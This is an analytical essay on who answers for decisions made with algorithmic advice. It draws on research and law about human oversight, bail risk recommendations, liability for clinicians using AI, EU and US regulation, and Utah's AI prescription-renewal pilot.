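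### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to state what control a person needs over an automated system. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the way she decided on it responds to reasons and is her own. A person acting under a severe phobia or a powerful drug isn't responding to reasons, and a victim of brainwashing isn't deciding in a way that is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

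Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system that recommends treatment at a 10% risk should recommend waiting if the risk is 5%, or if the patient minds the side effects twice as much. A system can give the right answer and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the photograph. It did well until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow. A hospital model could fail in the same way if it relied on which ward infected patients were usually in.

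Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who can properly answer for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he answers for his earlier decision to drink. If someone secretly drugged his tea, that person answers for the crash instead. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A clinician who knew for months that her software didn't show the 10% risk and never asked about it shares the fault for decisions she made without seeing it. If she asked to see it and the hospital refused, the hospital is at fault.

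These conditions help identify who might be accountable, but they do not establish that it should be the clinician. The person to whom an outcome is traced may be a designer, and the reasons the system tracks may be a legislator's. A fully automatic system could in principle satisfy both conditions. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Holding the clinician accountable requires the further claim that only she judged this patient's case.

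### Green's case against human oversight

Many governments allow algorithms to be used only if a person is involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Green concludes that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift accountability from the leaders who adopt these systems to the staff who use them.

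He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

Green's clearest example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The companies that made the system and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief said the technology had not failed, but had also acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers. A detective who knew that figure and still arrested a man on a match alone made a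 very poor decision, regardless of who bought the software. But the detective would not have faced that decision if the chief had not put the system into use.

Green's evidence that people are poor safety checks on algorithms does not show that they cannot answer for their decisions. A judge can explain why she jailed a defendant even if an algorithm would have judged the risk better. But the evidence does limit what others can fairly expect of people who use these tools. If most competent clinicians would have missed an error in a model's forecast, a clinician who missed it should answer for her reasoning, and the hospital should answer for the forecast.

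Green's objection also has less force when the machine checks the person. At Penda, the clinician enters her own decision before AI Consult comments, so she doesn't have to supervise a forecast she could not have made. Green considers it a promising design to have people decide before they see the advice. But he also argues that when an algorithm serves an unjust policy, good human oversight helps the policy run more smoothly and makes it harder to oppose, and no design can solve that problem.

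### Dividing the accountability

Green proposes institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision, and show by experiment that any human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Leo XIV likewise called for institutions with independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI.

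This fixes a weakness in the third premise. Institutions make choices that settle thousands of cases at once, even though they do not judge each case. If a hospital wrongly enters 10 units instead of 30 for an untreated infection, the treatment threshold rises from 6.7% to 20%, and its software will recommend waiting whenever a patient's probability of infection falls between those two figures. A clinician might reasonably follow that advice. The people who chose the number of units should have to defend it, preferably before anyone uses it.

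But a council that approved the software cannot tell a patient why she in particular went untreated. Both kinds of accountability are necessary, and they fit together if each party answers for what it decided:

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Her choice, given what she knew and could reasonably have found out |
| Hospital | The harm figures, the choice of software, and whether staff have time and authority to disagree |
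| Developer | The accuracy of the forecasts and honest warnings about their limits |
| Auditor | The fairness of the standard and the accuracy of the findings |

Sharing a single decision is riskier. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a responsibility gap as a case where something goes wrong and no participant is counterfactually responsible, meaning roughly that no one of them could have prevented it. If three doctors vote unanimously to withhold a treatment, each can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without her vote. A doctor who has the final say after hearing the other two cannot say this. This is a reason to give a grave decision to one named person, even when several people advise her.

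### Accountability for process and for outcome

Accountability is a matter of fairness to the people affected, but it may also change how well people decide. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1980s. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, they usually define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. They distinguish accountability for how one reached a judgment (the process) from accountability for how it turned out (the outcome).

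Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared accountability for process with accountability for results in 1996. They found that people judged probabilities better when they expected to explain their process, but not when they expected their results to be evaluated. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and process. People should not know the audience's views, because they tend to adopt them if they do. If they learn only after deciding that they must justify themselves, they tend to defend the decision they made.

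Later experiments suggest that process accountability is less widely useful than it had seemed. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, as when a fever always adds three points to a risk score. It had no advantage in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on others, as when a normal temperature is reassuring unless the patient takes a drug that suppresses fever. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify the process improves step-by-step analysis, which helps less when people judge a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment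 accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit from process accountability.

In a 2017 study, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those accountable for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Combining the two kept some of both benefits. Most real systems already combine them, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

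These findings conflict less than they seem to. The forecasters were scored on many questions, so luck could average out and they could learn from their mistakes. A clinician can learn almost nothing from one patient's outcome, so an audit should judge each decision by how she made it and use outcomes only to check forecasts and standards across many patients. Requiring written reasons may not improve the decisions of experts who rely on recognising patterns, but the patient is still entitled to those reasons.

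Lerner and Tetlock's conditions create a problem for such audits. Fairness requires the hospital to publish its standard, but clinicians who know what answer the auditor wants may give it without thinking. The hospital can partly solve this by publishing the harm figures and letting clinicians decide before they see what those figures imply for their patient.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

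People who expect to justify a choice may look for the option that is easiest to defend. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied a known effect in which more people choose A over B when a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice, presumably because "it beats that one" is an easy reason to give. The audience also affects which reasons are easy to give. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes how an advertising agency's researchers may favour analysis and its creative staff personal judgment, because their own colleagues respect those styles. Having to justify themselves can push the two groups further apart.

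In medicine, the fear is usually of a lawsuit. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties for a 2005 study, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, most often by ordering tests or treatments they would otherwise have thought unnecessary. The doctors reported this themselves, at a time of high insurance costs, and the survey did not measure how many patients were worse off.

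An audit could have the same effect even if it ignores outcomes. Some clinicians who wait at a recorded risk of 10% may, as in the earlier example, have unrecorded information that lowers the risk to 4%. For their patients, waiting has an expected harm of 1.2 units, against 2 for treatment. An auditor who sees only the record will fault these clinicians along with those who had no good reason to wait. If they all start treating to avoid criticism, each patient whose clinician had no good reason to wait gains 1 unit, and each of the others loses 0.8. If half the clinicians had a good reason, the audit does slightly more good than harm. If 60% did, the gains total 40 units per hundred such patients and the losses total 48. The audit reports would show complete success in both cases, because every recorded decision would match the standard.

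Letting clinicians enter a short reason for departing from the standard would prevent much of this loss, as long as auditors accept good reasons. But if a reason is required, clinicians may start entering stock phrases. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that someone followed a process from evidence that the process was adequate, and notes that the record of an override alone cannot show whether the person exercised judgment or just completed the required steps. To find out, reviewers would have to talk to some of the clinicians, including some who followed the advice.

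A hospital could also measure how defensively its clinicians decide when they are audited. It could tell a randomly chosen half of them that reviewers will examine the decisions they make over the next three months, and ask all of them to enter their own estimate of the patient's risk before choosing. If the audited clinicians treated patients whose risk they had put at 4% more often than the others did, the audit would be leading them to put their own protection ahead of their patients' interests.

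## How recommendations and audit records shift blame

An official recommendation can make a choice easier to defend. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation if she followed it, but has to defend herself alone if she didn't. In 2011 Kentucky gave its judges bail recommendations based on risk ratings. Because the ratings were already available to the judges, researchers could measure the effect of the advice separately from the effect of the forecast.

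### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within a day of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case, and could mention the defendant's risk level. The level came from a 24-point checklist, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

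From June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money, a decision Albright calls "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The cut-off score of 14 was a policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

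Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 are almost equally risky, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Albright compared defendants on either side of this cutoff before and after the law. Albright also made the same comparison at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where both sides got the same recommendation.

| Border | Extra chance of lenient bail just below it, before the law | After the law |
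|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The 6.5-point gap existed before anyone made recommendations. "Moderate" sounds safer than "high", and defendants just above the border more often had felony convictions. Subtracting this gap leaves 6.2 points, but the recommendation may not explain all of them, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. From the second row, Albright infers that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9). Wider use of the levels could therefore explain up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 for the recommendation itself. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30–40% for cases near the border.

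### Whether the advice made mistakes less costly

Albright's explanation is that judges worry about visible mistakes, which, because of selective labels, only a release can produce. In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected cost to her own reputation of each choice:

- Money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to her of jailing someone
- Lenient bail: the chance of misconduct × the cost to her of misconduct after lenient bail

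Suppose half the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and that a judge loses 1 unit of reputation when she jails someone and 10 when a defendant given lenient bail commits misconduct. She will demand money whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If the recommendation reduces her share of the blame, so that she loses only 5 units for misconduct, her threshold rises to 10%. She will then release a defendant with an 8% risk without demanding money, even though nobody's forecast has changed.

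In McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, Albright says that the legislature may now get some of the blame for a lenient choice. There is anecdotal support for this, as New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

However, the study measured decisions, not blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes. They may have found it easier to accept a default than to give even a short reason during a call of a few minutes. Or they may have learned something about risk from the recommendation, since the label "moderate" does not specify how many such defendants miss court. This last explanation is less plausible for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient bail for them rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.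 The other two explanations could still account for that rise.

Albright has good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but only suggestive evidence that they do so by shifting blame. Kentucky elects its district judges, so a further study could check whether recommendations matter more to judges who will soon face voters. It would need more data from before the law than Albright had, because the checklist had been used in that form for less than three months before the law.

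### Mock jurors and AI advice

Experiments on malpractice measure blame more directly. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied the result an AI had given for the same scan.

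| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

People blamed the radiologist much more when the AI had found the problem she missed. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed her only slightly less, if at all. Telling people how often the AI raised false alarms lowered the figure from 73% to 49% in the brain case but had much less effect in the cancer case.

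The jurors had some grounds for their judgment. If the radiologist saw the AI's warning before she signed her report, it was part of the information she had and gave her a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are false. If nine out of ten are false, a careful radiologist will reject most of them, but patients sue when she rejects one that was correct.

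Following an AI's advice can reduce the blame a doctor receives when the advice agrees with ordinary practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI recommended a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose brought no similar benefit, so a doctor who refuses unusual advice may be less protected from blame than he expects.

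Participants in both studies read a short description on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most claims never reach a jury. The percentages therefore do not show how often doctors would lose.

### A stored disagreement as evidence

Suppose software recommends treating patients with a recorded infection risk of 10%. Over a few years, a clinician delays treatment for 100 of them because her examinations reassured her. If she has read the signs correctly and their real risk is 4%, waiting is the better choice, but about four of them will still be infected. If one of those four sues, his lawyer can show the court that the software recommended treatment and the clinician decided against it. The 96 or so patients who were not infected have no reason to sue, so the court may never hear about them.

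The same record can protect her if she wrote down her reason at the time, such as "temperature falling since this morning, will re-examine at six". A court is likely to trust that note more than an explanation she gives after the lawsuit begins. The other 99 records would help her too. If the risk for these patients had been 10%, the chance of four or fewer infections would have been only about 2%. Her results are therefore good evidence that she had information the software did not.

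Leaving the reason box empty when overriding advice helps the patient's side in a dispute, and so does entering the same stock phrase in all 100 files. A log can also count against someone who follows advice, for example if it shows that she accepted a dangerous dose two seconds after it appeared.

Hospitals may worry that honest audits will supply evidence against their staff. In the United States, a 2005 federal law keeps some safety reviews out of court if a hospital prepares them for a registered patient safety organisation. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record. This distinction seems sensible because patients who dispute a decision need to see the advice and the clinician's reason, while staff may be more candid in a later review if nobody can use it to sue them.

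Fear of correction can also change which mistakes people make. Albright cites *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), in which David Almog and colleagues studied tennis umpires after tournaments let an automated camera system overrule them. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall. They stopped fewer rallies by wrongly calling a ball out, but they wrongly called more balls in. An audit could also push clinicians from one kind of error to another, so a hospital should count both kinds.

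### What was reasonable at the time

In many areas of law, courts are supposed to ignore hindsight. *Roe v Minister of Health* concerned two English patients who were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. On the evidence at trial, disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules of anaesthetic through invisible cracks, a danger doctors did not then know about. The Court of Appeal cleared the hospital in 1954, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles".

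The legal standards differ in how much room they leave for a poor choice:

| Person | Usual standard | How a decision can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in England | A responsible body of doctors would have supported the choice, and their view withstands logical analysis | No such body exists, or its reasoning does not hold up |
| Company director in Delaware | The business judgment rule, which protects informed decisions made in good faith without a conflict of interest | The director was grossly careless about getting informed |
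| American police officer who uses force | What a reasonable officer on the scene would have done | The force was unreasonable given what the officer faced |

Directors have the most leeway. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), however, Delaware's highest court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without studying its value. They were at fault for not seeking information, which an audit would treat as a separate decision from approving the sale.

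None of these standards requires the best action. If a clinician waits when the recorded risk is 7%, the expected harm is 2.1 units, compared with 2 for treatment. An audit might record the difference of 0.1 as a loss, but that is nowhere near negligence. Doing what colleagues do is not always enough to avoid liability, either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though few tugs carried radios. If a decision system becomes reliable and cheap, a court might fault a hospital for not using it.

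Juries struggle to set hindsight aside. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged beforehand thought the risk justified it. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not paying. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no clear difference. A record of the forecast and the reasons for the decision at least gives jurors evidence to weigh against the outcome.

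### European and American law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as in credit scoring and the courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

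Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Explicit consent is one exception, but people who consent can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant might have had no right to an explanation from either company, since the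 lender often does not know how the score works.

Override records could be important evidence of whether staff made the decisions. If a bank's staff rejected all 10,000 applicants who scored below a cutoff, the bank would struggle to argue that they had. Its argument would be much stronger if they had lent to 800 of those applicants and recorded their reasons. The ruling leaves open how much a score may influence a decision.

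American law on clinical software also depends on what a person can do with the output. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The software must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. A program that displays the 10% risk, the signs behind it and the two harms could meet the review condition, but one that displays only "treat" would not. The FDA is more lenient about single recommendations in its January 2026 guidance, but the guidance does not change the statute.

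The condition requires only that the software let users review the reasons for its recommendations. A clinician with 72 seconds per case may read none of them, even if they are all on her screen. If the software is exempt, the FDA has not checked it before sale, so she may be the only safeguard and also the person the patient sues.

### Utah's automatic renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service covers about 190 medicines and charges $4. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine's label and answer questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The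 system can only renew existing prescriptions, and it must pass unclear cases to a physician.

At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that once patients have received 250 renewals in a group of medicines, the state may let the system send that group's renewals directly to the pharmacist. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively, according to Nonalgorithmic, and after that the system works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician.

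Every prescription carries a physician's name because the system follows a protocol that physicians set. If the system issues 10,000 renewals on its own and 1% are wrong, 100 patients have a wrong prescription under the licence of a doctor who saw none of them. She can fairly be held accountable for the protocol and for continuing to check its results, but she had no chance to notice that one patient's kidneys had begun to fail.

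The state requires the companies in its pilots to insure themselves, forbids them to disclaim liability broadly, and says that patients keep all their legal remedies. But Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reporting that Doctronic's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that there is a doctor–patient relationship. Patients might therefore find their legal remedies hard to use.

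The patient may also lack the evidence. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts the system from the usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The company could use the log to defend a renewal, while the patient might need a court's help to see it.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing each renewal, News From The States reports. That was a fair answer for the first phase but does not cover the second. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

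The results so far do not settle the argument. Doctronic reported 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. It claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a rate. A few hundred renewals are also not enough to reveal rare harms.

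### The clinician's veto

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that a prescribing system should stop and call a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. For this to work, its confidence has to be calibrated, so that it is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. They also want the system to distinguish two reasons for low confidence. If doctors themselves disagree about the best treatment, it should show the competing options. If it has data on too few similar patients, it should show the clinical facts without a recommendation, because the clinician might otherwise defer to a guess.

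In a survey of 136 American prescribers, mostly from one hospital system, two-thirds would not permit AI prescribing without such a mechanism. Even for low-risk refills for patients without complex conditions, only 23.5% supported prescribing without a clinician's sign-off.

The survey also described cases in which an AI's new prescription had seriously harmed a patient. When no clinician had reviewed the prescription, respondents held the developer, the regulator and the health system much more responsible than the clinician or patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had admitted low confidence and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway. Clinicians have an interest in that answer, but it is reasonable because they could have refused the prescription only in the cases they reviewed. The mock jurors' reactions suggest that the public may be less forgiving of doctors who use AI,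 though the jurors did not judge a doctor who had never seen the case.

Clinicians can veto only the cases that reach them. Some of the medicines on Utah's list need regular blood tests, and the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article notes that public documents do not show that the system can see the results. If it cannot, it could assign high confidence to a case in which the patient's last test was alarming, and never refer it to a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records for the pilot. Without that access, better calibration would help only with doubts that arise from patients' reports or the pharmacy records the system can find.

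LaRocco and colleagues accept that their conditions would leave little autonomy in the usual sense. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would instead let AI qualify as a prescriber in its own right. Utah's second phase falls between the two, because a machine decides but a doctor's name is on the result. In the first phase, the reviewing physician can refuse a renewal, so she can fairly be held responsible for approving it if she has the time and information to judge. Once renewals are issued without a physician seeing them, the company should be responsible for each one, and the physician for the protocol she approved.
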